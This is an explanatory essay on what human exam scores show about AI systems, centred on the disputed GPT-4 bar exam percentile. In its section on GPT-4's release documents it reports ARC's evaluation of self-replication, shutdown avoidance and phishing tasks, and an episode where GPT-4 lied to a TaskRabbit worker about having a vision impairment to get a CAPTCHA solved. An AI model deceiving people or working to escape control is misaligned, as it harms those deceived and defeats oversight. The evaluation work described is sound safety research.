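# Human exams as a measure of AI: effects on risk perception and policy

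## What a human exam score measures, and what changes when an AI sits the exam

AI developers often describe a system's abilities by reporting its score on an exam written for people, such as a bar exam, a medical licensing exam or a mathematics olympiad. This practice took hold in 2023, when OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4, a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text). The report compared GPT-4's results on the SAT, the LSAT and other exams with human candidates' scores. Reports on the rival models Llama 3 and Claude 3 had similar tables, as Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*. Such results reach newspapers and legislatures, where they can affect how dangerous people think AI is.

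A test of this sort is human-normed, meaning that people interpret its scores by comparing them with how humans perform on it. Researchers use the broader term "benchmark" for any fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets them compare AI systems. Many benchmarks take their questions from human exams, but plenty have no human comparison.

### How an exam gets its meaning

Comparisons with humans usually use a percentile, the share of a stated comparison group that scored below a given result. The percentile can depend heavily on the group, as Vietnam's national school-leaving exam shows. The country's education ministry publishes the papers, the answer keys and the marks of over a million candidates. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, used those records to mark eight AI models exactly as the state marks its pupils. In Economics and Law, a mark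 of 6.00 out of 10 beat about 8% of candidates in 2025 and about 74% in 2026. The structure and marking rules were the same in both years, but the 2026 paper was much harder. The choice of comparison group was also central to the dispute over GPT-4's bar exam percentile.

Marking rules also affect the result. One part of the Vietnamese exam groups true/false statements in fours and gives a candidate who gets three of the four right 0.50 points rather than 0.75. AI researchers normally ignore such rules and count correct answers. Applying the ministry's rule to Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download, lowered its 2025 History result from the 90th percentile to the 77th.

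Candidates never see the work that goes into a test before it can produce a percentile. Sühr and colleagues describe this work using a personality test as their example. The designers decide which trait they want to measure and in whom, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89. They write questions, or items, that should track the trait. They try the items on a sample of those adults, estimate how strongly each item tracks the trait, revise the set and try again. They score individuals only after this calibration.

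A licensing board uses an exam score to predict how a candidate will handle a client or a patient, which nobody can observe in an afternoon. The prediction relies on the fact that someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. A single general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in human scores, according to figures that Ilić and Gignac (2023) cite in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. That leaves at least half the variance unexplained, so even among humans the inference fails for many individuals.

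Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability its users say it measures. Sühr and colleagues favour a strict definition of validity by Denny Borsboom and co-authors, under which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the result. When a student gets a high mark by memorising a leaked answer key, knowledge of the subject did not cause the mark, so the mark does not measure that knowledge.

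### The same questions, a different test-taker

Sühr and colleagues use a standard model from psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, to say what can go wrong when the test-taker is an AI:

X = α + λξ + ε

X is the result on an item, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the hidden trait, α is the average result of test-takers whose ξ is zero, and ε is noise. The important term is λ, the loading, which is how much the result rises with each unit of the trait. Formally, λ is the covariance of X and ξ divided by the variance of ξ. A high result is good evidence of the trait if λ is large, but if λ is close to zero, people and systems get high or low results for other reasons.

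If λ differs between people and AI systems, the same X corresponds to different amounts of ξ, and converting an AI's score into an ability with the human formula gives a wrong answer even when the exam is marked correctly. A test avoids this problem if it has measurement invariance, which means that it relates to the underlying ability in the same way in both groups, so their scores are comparable. The psychologist William Meredith defined this formally as F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ), meaning that among test-takers with equal ξ, the distribution of scores is the same in every group g.

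Test-makers worried that an exam might measure different things in different groups long before anyone gave exams to computers. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a mathematics test taken by both native English speakers and English learners. The test-makers estimate how hard each item is within each group. If an item is harder for the learners than their mathematical ability explains, it is partly measuring English, and the test-makers can drop it.

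Using an exam score to compare an AI's judgment with a person's can produce a large error. Suppose an exam has 70 recall items and 30 judgment items, each worth a point. A person who gets 80% of each right scores 56 + 24 = 80. An AI with perfect recall that gets a third of the judgment items right scores 70 + 10 = 80. Both are at the same percentile, but on tasks that need judgment the person would be right 80% of the time and the AI a third of the time.

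In the equation, let ξ be the share of judgment items a test-taker gets right. If recall and judgment always match in people, a person's total is 100ξ, so α is 0 and λ is 100. For AI systems with perfect recall, the total is 70 + 30ξ, so α is 70 and λ is 30. A score of 80 therefore corresponds to a ξ of 0.8 for a person but about 0.33 for one of these AI systems.

A reader who assumes a human profile can also underrate an AI's judgment. A system that gets all 30 judgment items right and 50 of the 70 recall items also scores 80. Scores also depend on the mix of items. On an exam with 30 recall items and 70 judgment items, the person still scores 80, while the AI with perfect recall drops to about 53. Real test sets have fairly arbitrary mixes. MMLU, a popular benchmark of multiple-choice questions, has 303 questions on chemistry and 1,763 on law, so a plain average across questions gives law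 almost six times the weight of chemistry.

Sühr and colleagues give one measured example of a real system departing from the human pattern, on the personality item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 over 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait explains about 36% of the variance in people's answers and 6% in the model's. This is thin evidence about exams, because it concerns a personality item and a model from 2023, and it treats repeated runs of one model as a population, which Sühr and colleagues concede is disputable.

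The Vietnamese results are stronger evidence because they come from a real exam and recent models. Nguyen and colleagues ranked eighteen exam papers by the candidates' average mark and again by each model's mark. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.04 for Qwen3.5-27B, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, and between −0.14 and 0.22 for the five closed models (those not released for download). Candidates found the 2025 Mathematics paper hardest, averaging 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it, placing above 99.95% of them. It ranked lowest against candidates in History, which they found easier than Mathematics. The small number of papers doesn't seem to explain the lack of agreement, because the rankings based on Qwen3.5-27B's marks and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were nearly the same (a correlation of 0.86).

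*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that in most datasets, a question's difficulty for language models had little or no positive correlation with measures of its difficulty for people. So human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for AI, is a poor guide to how well AI will perform.

A good objection to the toy example is that abilities are correlated in AI systems too. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in language models' scores, a larger share than in people, though they suspected that the similarity of the tests had inflated the figure. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Benchmark correlations*, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. A model that scores higher than others on one test will therefore probably do so on the next.

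But these are facts about how models differ from one another. In a hypothetical series of AI systems, recall climbs from 80% to 100% while judgment climbs from 10% to 33%. The two abilities always rise together, yet every system has far worse judgment than a person with the same total score. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adds that the common factor in AI scores tends to be a proxy for model size, which has no counterpart in human populations.

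People and models are hard to place on a single scale because they find different tasks difficult. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, places nine tiers of human test-takers, from the average person to committees of experts, alongside the models. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. A single score per test-taker cannot capture both patterns, so the paper uses four. By September 2026, the best models ranked above every human tier on science questions but still below the experts on puzzles. Scores exist for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, so the exact positions are uncertain, but the contrast is large. Researchers call performance jagged when a model succeeds at some tasks that people find hard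 and fails at some that people find easy.

### What an exam does not observe

In an exam, someone else has chosen the problem and made sure that it has an answer. The exam doesn't test whether the candidate can work on a project for a week, use a database or write a program to check a result, or find and fix a mistake made days earlier. Examiners can tolerate this omission with people because they know that most adults who can pass a chemistry exam can also do a week's work, but they have no such background knowledge about AI.

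The evidence suggests that long tasks draw on a partly separate ability. In the four-axis analysis, benchmarks of long tasks formed their own axis. In the summer of 2026, the best models were only about level with a skilled generalist on that axis, although they had already passed every human tier on science questions. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found one large common component and a small second one, of borderline statistical significance, that separated skill at long tasks from skill at vision and mathematics. Singapore's AI safety institute likewise leaves tests of tool use and long tasks out of its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), because they raise extra questions of method, such as how to design the software around the model and the closed environment in which it works.

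A human exam score does not measure autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal through many actions without a person directing each step. Autonomy matters for risk mainly when combined with a dangerous capability, one that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping someone make a biological weapon. A system that can spend days searching a company's network by itself is a much bigger problem than one that can spot a flaw when an expert shows it the right page of code, yet both might get the same mark on a written security exam.

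When the concern is that people will misuse an AI system, the relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the system than with the resources they would otherwise use. Measuring uplift requires comparing two groups of people, so the AI's own exam score cannot establish it. A model could answer 90% of a microbiology exam correctly and provide no uplift if its users could have found the same answers in a textbook, while a model that scored 60% could provide considerable uplift if it was good at the practical details that textbooks omit.

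Exams also measure what a system can do rather than how it will behave. A high mark does not show whether the system will refuse a dangerous request, cut corners to finish a job, or behave differently when nobody is marking. It also does not show what users will do with the system. Aspen Digital's primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025) points out that benchmarks, which developers can run before release, do not capture how people interact with a system afterwards or its long-term risks.

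### How well benchmark-makers support their claims

The gap between score and claim is common across AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic review of it. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened them down to 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. They then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring it used, and what its makers claimed.

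Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. Most (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), for example, describes a workshop where specialists in AI measurement could not agree on what "reasoning" means for a machine. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers often cannot tell whether one model's small lead over another is real. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, while 38.2% drew on human exams or other existing material. Agreement between two reviewers coding the same paper was moderate, so the decimals deserve little weight, but only extensive miscoding would reverse the overall finding.

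An exam that works well for people can be a poor benchmark for AI. The review gives the example of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for teenagers. Candidates sit it without calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This suits the candidates, but it means the exam doesn't test arithmetic with large numbers, which language models have struggled with. A model's success on the AIME therefore would not predict success at such arithmetic.

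*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives policymakers three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the evidence connect the two? The brief separates things that a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstract ones, such as intelligence. It then checks the evidence for five kinds of validity: whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with an established standard, captures the intended concept, carries over to other settings, and takes account of the consequences of its use.

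In the brief, Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs average 65%. They judge that a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Claiming that it can answer specialist questions across the sciences needs more evidence, such as results from medicine and engineering and from questions without answer options. A high score gives very little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. They call these judgments subjective, but the method is useful because it tests the claim drawn from a score rather than the score itself. They also warn that a mismatch between the evidence and the claim can lead to false confidence in unsafe systems or needless limits on safe ones.

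### The case for exams

Human exams have advantages that a new benchmark from a university or a company rarely has. The public knows roughly what it takes to pass one, and the AI company did not write the questions and cannot change the answer key. Exams like Vietnam's also have a new paper every year and a full distribution of human marks.

The best-known defence of benchmarks in general is Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025). Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, grants nearly all the criticisms but argues that benchmarks have worked anyway, because the ranking of models carries over from one dataset to another even though their exact scores do not. The most striking evidence concerns ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers built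 a dataset called ImageNot, similar in size but otherwise as different as possible, trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and got the same ranking.

Hardt qualifies this for current language models. They train on much of the internet, so nobody knows how well each one's training has prepared it for a given test. Also, when a benchmark averages many tasks, adding a few weak models can change the order at the top. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) measured the effect of differences in preparation, using 61 models and 24 benchmarks. With the models as released, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.52, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. When every model was given the same training on each benchmark's training questions, agreement rose to 0.76. All of these models were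 small, so the figures may differ for the leading ones. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.73 has a different weakness. It covers models released years apart, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

The rankings can thus reasonably be called "fairly stable", which gives exams a legitimate use. If a new model scores well above last year's on an exam that neither has seen, it has very likely improved. Sühr and colleagues accept the value of rankings, but reply that a stable order among models does not justify comparing models with people, who learned from different material in a different way. This seems right, and it is a particular problem for exams, because the comparison with people is the reason for choosing an exam. Their slogan, to stop giving AI human tests, goes further than their argument requires. The argument counts against taking a pass mark to mean that a model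 has a professional's competence, but not against using exams to track progress.

### From a score to a law

If exam results affect policy, they do so in steps. A score leads to a headline, which leads to a belief about the AI's ability, then a belief about risk, and then a demand for policy. Companies help shape the headline because they put chosen benchmark results into press releases and blog posts with each new model, as Baack (2026) observes. These announcements and headlines can easily omit the comparison group and the marking rule. Readers who then picture a person with the same score assume the AI has that person's other abilities too, as in the toy example.

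It is harder to predict how people's beliefs about an AI's ability will affect their beliefs about its risk. Someone who reads that an AI has passed a medical exam may become more afraid of AI in general, or may trust it more and worry less. Neither reaction is based on evidence about autonomy, dangerous capabilities or uplift. A person can also believe that a risk is serious without any sense of policy urgency, meaning a view on how soon and how strongly government should act.

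Each step needs its own evidence. An experiment might show that exam scores lead people to overestimate an AI's ability without showing that this belief affects any votes. Legislators can also act for other reasons, such as a cyberattack or a wave of layoffs, so a law passed after a famous exam result may have nothing to do with it.

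## GPT-4 and the bar exam, 2023

GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Examination, which many US states use to license lawyers, drew more attention than any other AI exam result in 2023. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes the exam, which takes 12 hours over two days. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions, write six essays, and complete two "performance tests", in which they draft a document such as a legal memo from supplied materials. The multiple-choice questions are worth 200 of the 400 points, the essays 120 and the performance tests 80. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273, and a strong result on one part can make up for a weak one on another.

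At the end of 2022, law professors Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz reported in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 trailed human candidates by about 17 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions. They expected a model to pass that part within 18 months, but one did so in less than three.

### The score

*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the 297 score. It first circulated as a draft in March 2023, the week OpenAI released GPT-4. Two of its four authors worked for Casetext, a legal software company whose assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4 (LawNext, 2023). They had a commercial interest in a good result, but they put GPT-4's essay answers online for anyone to check.

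The researchers used an official practice exam for the multiple-choice half, and GPT-4 got 75.7% right, against a human average of 68%. It did best in contracts (88.1%) and worst in civil procedure (61.1%), and it fell below the human average in constitutional law and torts. The essays and performance tests came from the July 2022 exam. The researchers gave GPT-4 the essay questions one sub-question at a time, lightly reworded, because it gave more detailed answers that way. Two of the researchers marked the answers and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 6, where 4 is generally a pass. The converted scores were 157 for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests, for a total of 297, compared with 213 for ChatGPT, the previous model.

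### How a footnote became a headline

The draft by Katz and colleagues reported GPT-4's result mainly in points. It mentioned the percentile in a footnote, which said that "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration" would place GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile. OpenAI put the claim in the abstract of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which described "a score around the top 10% of test takers". The report's table of exam results listed "~90th" and 298 points, one point more than in the draft, which matches what Katz's team expected from their best prompt. The report cited sources for its percentiles on other exams but none for this one.

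Reporters repeated the percentile without asking which test-takers it referred to. Karen Sloan reported for Reuters that AI could now outperform most law school graduates on the exam. ABA Journal and Forbes put the figure in their headlines, *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* and "GPT-4 Beats 90% of Lawyers Trying to Pass the Bar". Illinois Tech, Katz's own university, went furthest, announcing in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) proof that an AI program could do complex legal tasks as well as humans or better. Casetext listed The Wall Street Journal, The New York Times and The Late Show with Stephen Colbert among the outlets that had covered the story. A year later, Alexander (2024), in *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, still called the exam result one of the most celebrated moments of the AI revolution.

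OpenAI had also published results on the SAT and the GRE, but they got less attention. Sean Silverman, a bar exam tutor, told Sloan that this was because of the bar exam's reputation for difficulty, and that people might be less impressed by a pass on a test for high-schoolers. If he was right, readers were judging the model by how hard the exam is for people, which is human projection.

### Which test-takers?

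Eric Martínez, a doctoral student at MIT with a Harvard law degree, investigated where the 90th percentile figure came from. He posted his first version on 18 May 2023, two days after a US Senate hearing on AI. The figures below come from the published version, *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024).

The NCBE does not publish percentiles for the exam, and states generally don't either. The best-known substitutes are charts that Illinois released for its own similar exam until 2019. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on the February 2019 chart, while GPT-4's score is at about the 68th on the July 2018 chart.

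The gap exists because the February and July exams draw different candidates. Most law students graduate in the spring and take the exam in July, while many February candidates failed in July and are trying again. In Illinois in February 2021, repeaters outnumbered first-timers by 426 to 284. Repeaters do much worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-timers. The median February 2019 candidate scored about 264 on the Uniform Bar Examination's scale, and the median July candidate about 282. A score of 298 therefore ranks much higher among February candidates than among July candidates.

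July candidates include repeaters too, an estimated 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's standing among first-timers alone. Nobody publishes that distribution. He assumed that it was roughly bell-shaped, with a mean of 287.6, which is double the official first-timer mean of 143.8 for the multiple-choice half. To get the spread, he used

σ = (x − μ) / z

where x is New York's pass mark, μ is the mean, and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean that corresponds to New York's failure rate. His results imply a standard deviation σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile.

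Finally, he compared GPT-4 with people who had passed. By his estimates, about 31 of every 100 first-time takers score below 270, the most common pass mark, so about 69 pass. About 62 score below GPT-4's 298, so about 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%, score lower than GPT-4. The paper's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of this group, but its results section and tables put it at the 45th, which matches this calculation.

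| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The lowest figure, which puts GPT-4 at the 15th percentile on written work among those who passed, is also the least reliable. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone with a written score below 135, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them would have passed because of high multiple-choice scores, as GPT-4 could have. Including them would probably raise GPT-4's percentile by a few points, though it would stay well below the median.

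The right row depends on the claim. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that first-timers are the fairest group in general, and that people who passed are the fairest for comparing GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. February candidates are hard to justify for either purpose. The correction also lowers GPT-3.5, from the 10th percentile that OpenAI reported to about the 2nd among first-timers, so the jump between the two models is still 60 percentile points.

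### Was it really 297?

Martínez then checked the score by running the multiple-choice questions 50 times, and got 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. Accuracy depended on the prompt. When he simply asked GPT-4 to answer each question, it got 70.9%, which would be at the 48th percentile on the multiple-choice half among people who passed. With worked examples and a carefully formatted prompt, it got 79.5%, which would be at the 82nd. The original score may therefore understate what GPT-4 could do on that half with better prompting, as Katz's team had said themselves.

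*Caveat Lector* (2024) objected instead that GPT-4 had probably seen old bar exam questions and their answers in training, and that OpenAI's documents did not mention checking for this. The objection looks weak, because the technical report describes scoring each exam with and without previously seen questions and reporting the lower score. Katz and colleagues add that OpenAI checked every question they used and found none in the training data. Outsiders could not repeat that check, but there is no particular reason to think it was wrong.

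The essay marks are harder to defend. Official graders are trained, use a detailed rubric, and first mark 30 anonymous practice essays until they agree on what a 5 out of 6 looks like. Katz's two markers were experienced lawyers, but they did none of this. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that Maryland publishes, whose scores are not public. They also knew that they were marking GPT-4. They asked other lawyers to review samples, and those lawyers gave equal or higher marks, but they had no rubric either.

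GPT-4's results on other writing exams add to the doubt. OpenAI reported that it scored at about the 54th percentile in GRE writing and between the 8th and 22nd in AP English Literature, no better than GPT-3.5 on either exam. GPT-4 could have improved greatly on legal essays alone, since they reward knowledge of rules more than style, but confirming this would require more careful marking than these essays got.

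Small marking errors can change the percentile a great deal because many candidates have similar scores. Martínez calculates that a score nine points lower on the written half would drop GPT-4 from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on that half. Such errors are much less likely to have changed whether GPT-4 passed. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez accepts that the markers would have to have been extremely generous to pass it wrongly.

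### The reply

Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile figure in Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They called it conservative because they had thrown out some high essay scores and had compared GPT-4 with candidates from before the pandemic, when students were probably better prepared. Neither reason addresses the objection. Discarding high marks affects GPT-4's score, but the dispute was over which candidates to compare it with. The July chart that puts GPT-4 at the 68th percentile is from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic.

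They also promised that the final version of their paper, which came out in April 2024, would clear up misunderstandings. It still reports 297 points and a pass by a wide margin. But it drops the draft's statement that language models "can meet the standard applied to human lawyers", which Reuters had quoted in its first story, and concedes that the team could not reproduce the official marking process. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters in 2023 and declined to comment for Tech Brew's *Can GPT-4 do as well on the bar exam as OpenAI claims?* (2024), which covered the published re-evaluation. Later researchers have tended to use the lower percentiles. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), for example, gives the 68th and 45th.

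### What a pass shows about practising law

Even if GPT-4 had beaten 90% of first-time candidates, that would not show that it could do a lawyer's job. Whether the exam measures that ability is a question of construct validity. Martínez points out that the exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that answering multiple-choice questions is not what lawyers do at work. Candidates also have little reason to aim for more than a pass, because a 330 on the bar exam earns the same licence as a 275, whereas a higher LSAT score can get a student into a better law school. A high percentile on the bar exam therefore means less than it seems to, even among humans.

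The bar examiners defended the profession more than they defended the exam. On the day of the first reports, the NCBE said that lawyers have skills from education and experience that "AI cannot currently match". A few months later Oranje (2023), its head of assessment, wrote in the organisation's magazine that he was surprised and disappointed that GPT-4 had not got a perfect score. His reasoning was that a system with access to so much legal expertise ought to be able to answer everything on a bar exam. It fell short, he thought, because it had also learned from a great many non-experts. He wanted people to keep making the important decisions, and he saw uses for AI in marking essays and drafting questions. (Oranje also misreported the claim, attaching the 90th percentile to the multiple-choice section alone.)

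If, as he argues, wide access to legal texts is enough for a perfect score, then the exam mostly tests knowledge and not the skills that AI "cannot currently match". That may not matter much for human candidates, who, unlike GPT-4, have three years of law school behind them and will usually start out under supervision.

Some critics were quick to question exams as a measure of AI. In February 2023, before GPT-4's release, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, looked into reports that ChatGPT had passed a business school exam. She rewrote a question it had answered well, keeping the underlying problem the same, and it got the new version wrong. A few days after GPT-4 came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that professional exams overweight subject knowledge and underweight practical skills, which are harder to test.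 They suggested studying how professionals perform when they use the tool. Their criticism of exams holds up better than any assumption that the models would stay weak.

Models have improved a lot since then. In 2023 law professors at the University of Maryland gave GPT-4 grades between C− and B on their final exams. Members of the same faculty repeated the exercise in 2025 with OpenAI's o3, which earned three A+ grades and nothing below a B. In *Putting GPT-4o to the Sword* (2024), GPT-4o got 15 of 20 sample multiple-choice questions from the bar exam right, the same rate as GPT-4, though 20 questions are too few to detect anything but a large difference. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI reported that ChatGPT and three specialist products all outscored a group of lawyers on 200 legal research questions, which are closer to legal work than the bar exam is. The leading models of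 late 2026 are considerably stronger than any of these, and passing the bar exam is no longer a useful way to tell them apart.

### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Martínez worried that the publicity would lead lawyers, judges and people representing themselves to trust GPT-4 with work it could not do. A famous example of misplaced trust soon followed in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case about an injury on a flight. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer, used ChatGPT for research, and it made up several court decisions that went into a brief. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

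The exam claim could not have caused the lawyers' mistake, because they filed their brief on 1 March 2023 and OpenAI announced GPT-4 and its bar exam result on 14 March. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 at the time, and the main published finding about that model and the bar exam was that it could not yet pass. Schwartz told the court that he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine and had not imagined that it could invent cases, a mistake he could have made without hearing of any exam.

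Many more cases of invented citations followed. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of them, which had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025, many involving people who had no lawyer. The exam claim could in principle have contributed to any of the cases after March 2023. But the number of people using chatbots for legal work also grew enormously, which would have produced more invented citations even if nobody's trust had changed. To separate the two effects, researchers would need lawyers' own accounts of why they trusted the tool, or an experiment in which only some lawyers were shown the claim. Martínez offers neither, and presents the danger as plausible rather than demonstrated.

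GPT-4 could pass the bar exam by a wide margin and still invent cases. The exam's performance tests include a "Library" of all the legal authorities a candidate needs and instructions to treat them as new, so candidates never have to find a real precedent or confirm that one exists. Katz and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that GPT-4 mostly kept to the supplied materials, but a lawyer doing research has no such file. They warned in the conclusion of their draft paper that GPT-4 might "hallucinate sources". Sloan's Reuters story reported the pass and the bar examiners' reservation, but not that warning.

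### The other test in GPT-4's release documents

OpenAI's technical report also contained much more direct evidence about how dangerous GPT-4 was. This evidence was in the "system card", an account of GPT-4's risks that came after the appendices, more than 50 pages after the abstract. Before the release, OpenAI had given early versions of GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could autonomously make money, set up copies of itself on other computers and avoid shutdown.

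ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that ran in a loop, because a chatbot can't do any of this by producing text alone. The model wrote out its reasoning and chose an action, then the program carried out the action and returned the result. GPT-4 could run code, hand parts of the job to copies of itself, and use a small amount of money and an account with a language model service. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs.

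ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself and gathering resources. The result was preliminary, as OpenAI said, because ARC could not train the model further for these tasks or test the version that OpenAI eventually released, which was better at solving problems and could handle longer texts. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require both the released version and further training.

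In August, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) gave a fuller account in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They tested four agents, three based on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, such as finding a password in a set of files. In the phishing task, a GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions and wrote a decent fake invitation from Harvard, but it had researched a different person with the same name as the target. Agents often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed to recover when something went wrong. The bar exam doesn't test this kind of recovery, because an error on one question doesn't affect the next.

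News coverage of ARC's work concentrated on one episode, in which GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. Business Insider's *The latest version of ChatGPT told a TaskRabbit worker* (2023) and Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Impersonated a Blind Person to Fool a Taskrabbit* both led with the lie and left the finding that GPT-4 was ineffective out of their headlines.

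The transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* makes the episode look much less autonomous. The researchers' prompt told GPT-4 to hire a human and supplied a false name, and a researcher operated the web browser for it. When GPT-4 got stuck on a CAPTCHA, the researcher replaced its reasoning with a hint that the worker could solve it. GPT-4 itself decided to lie, which is a real finding about its behaviour, but the CAPTCHA expired before it could use the answer, so it never got into the account. OpenAI's summary in the system card left out the hint and the failure. ARC's evaluators wrote that the episode had received more attention than they expected.

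There seems to be no systematic count of the coverage, so any comparison rests on headlines and on where OpenAI put each result. On that evidence, the exam percentile got the most attention, the TaskRabbit lie got a fair amount, and ARC's finding about autonomy got very little. The two popular stories both made GPT-4 seem more capable of acting alone than ARC had found it to be. ARC's finding would have reassured a reader who feared in March 2023 that a system in the "top 10%" of future lawyers could soon be operating unchecked on the internet.

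The system card also reported less reassuring findings, which the exam table did not reflect either. In an early and informal measure of uplift, expert testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions relevant to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and found that in some cases it cut research time by several hours without loss of accuracy. In cybersecurity, testers found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them.

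ARC's result was also limited evidence about later models. Kinniment and colleagues judged that the agents they tested were far from being able to survive and spread on their own, but warned that they could not rule out this ability in the next generation on the basis of their 12 tasks. Better supporting software or further training might also make the existing models much more capable.

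## Experiments on how people interpret AI test results

News coverage of GPT-4's bar exam result doesn't show what readers concluded from it. To study how people draw such conclusions, researchers have shown them how an AI system did on one task and asked them to predict how it would do on others. In separate experiments, political scientists and economists have told people about AI's likely effects and then asked what government should do. Results are mostly consistent across the prediction experiments, but some results from the policy experiments conflict. Most of the policy experiments concern jobs.

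### Predicting ChatGPT's results in school mathematics

Two Harvard economists, Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, introduced the term "human projection" in *Human Learning about AI* (2025). To study it, they needed questions whose difficulty they could measure separately for people and for AI. They used 414 multiple-choice items from TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Many had never been online, so ChatGPT could not have memorised those.

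Adults recruited online answered the items, and each item got about 41 answers on average. Dreyfuss and Raux measured an item's human difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. They then gave each item once to ChatGPT, using the August 2023 version running GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the items that almost everyone got right and about a fifth of those that almost everyone got wrong. None of the human test-takers showed this pattern.

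In December 2023, 911 other people predicted ChatGPT's results, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each participant tried to solve ten items and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the other person, had got each one right. They earned a small bonus for accurate estimates. The instructions for people predicting ChatGPT's results didn't mention human test-takers, so they didn't prompt them to compare the two.

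| | Prediction for ChatGPT | ChatGPT's actual result | Prediction for a person |
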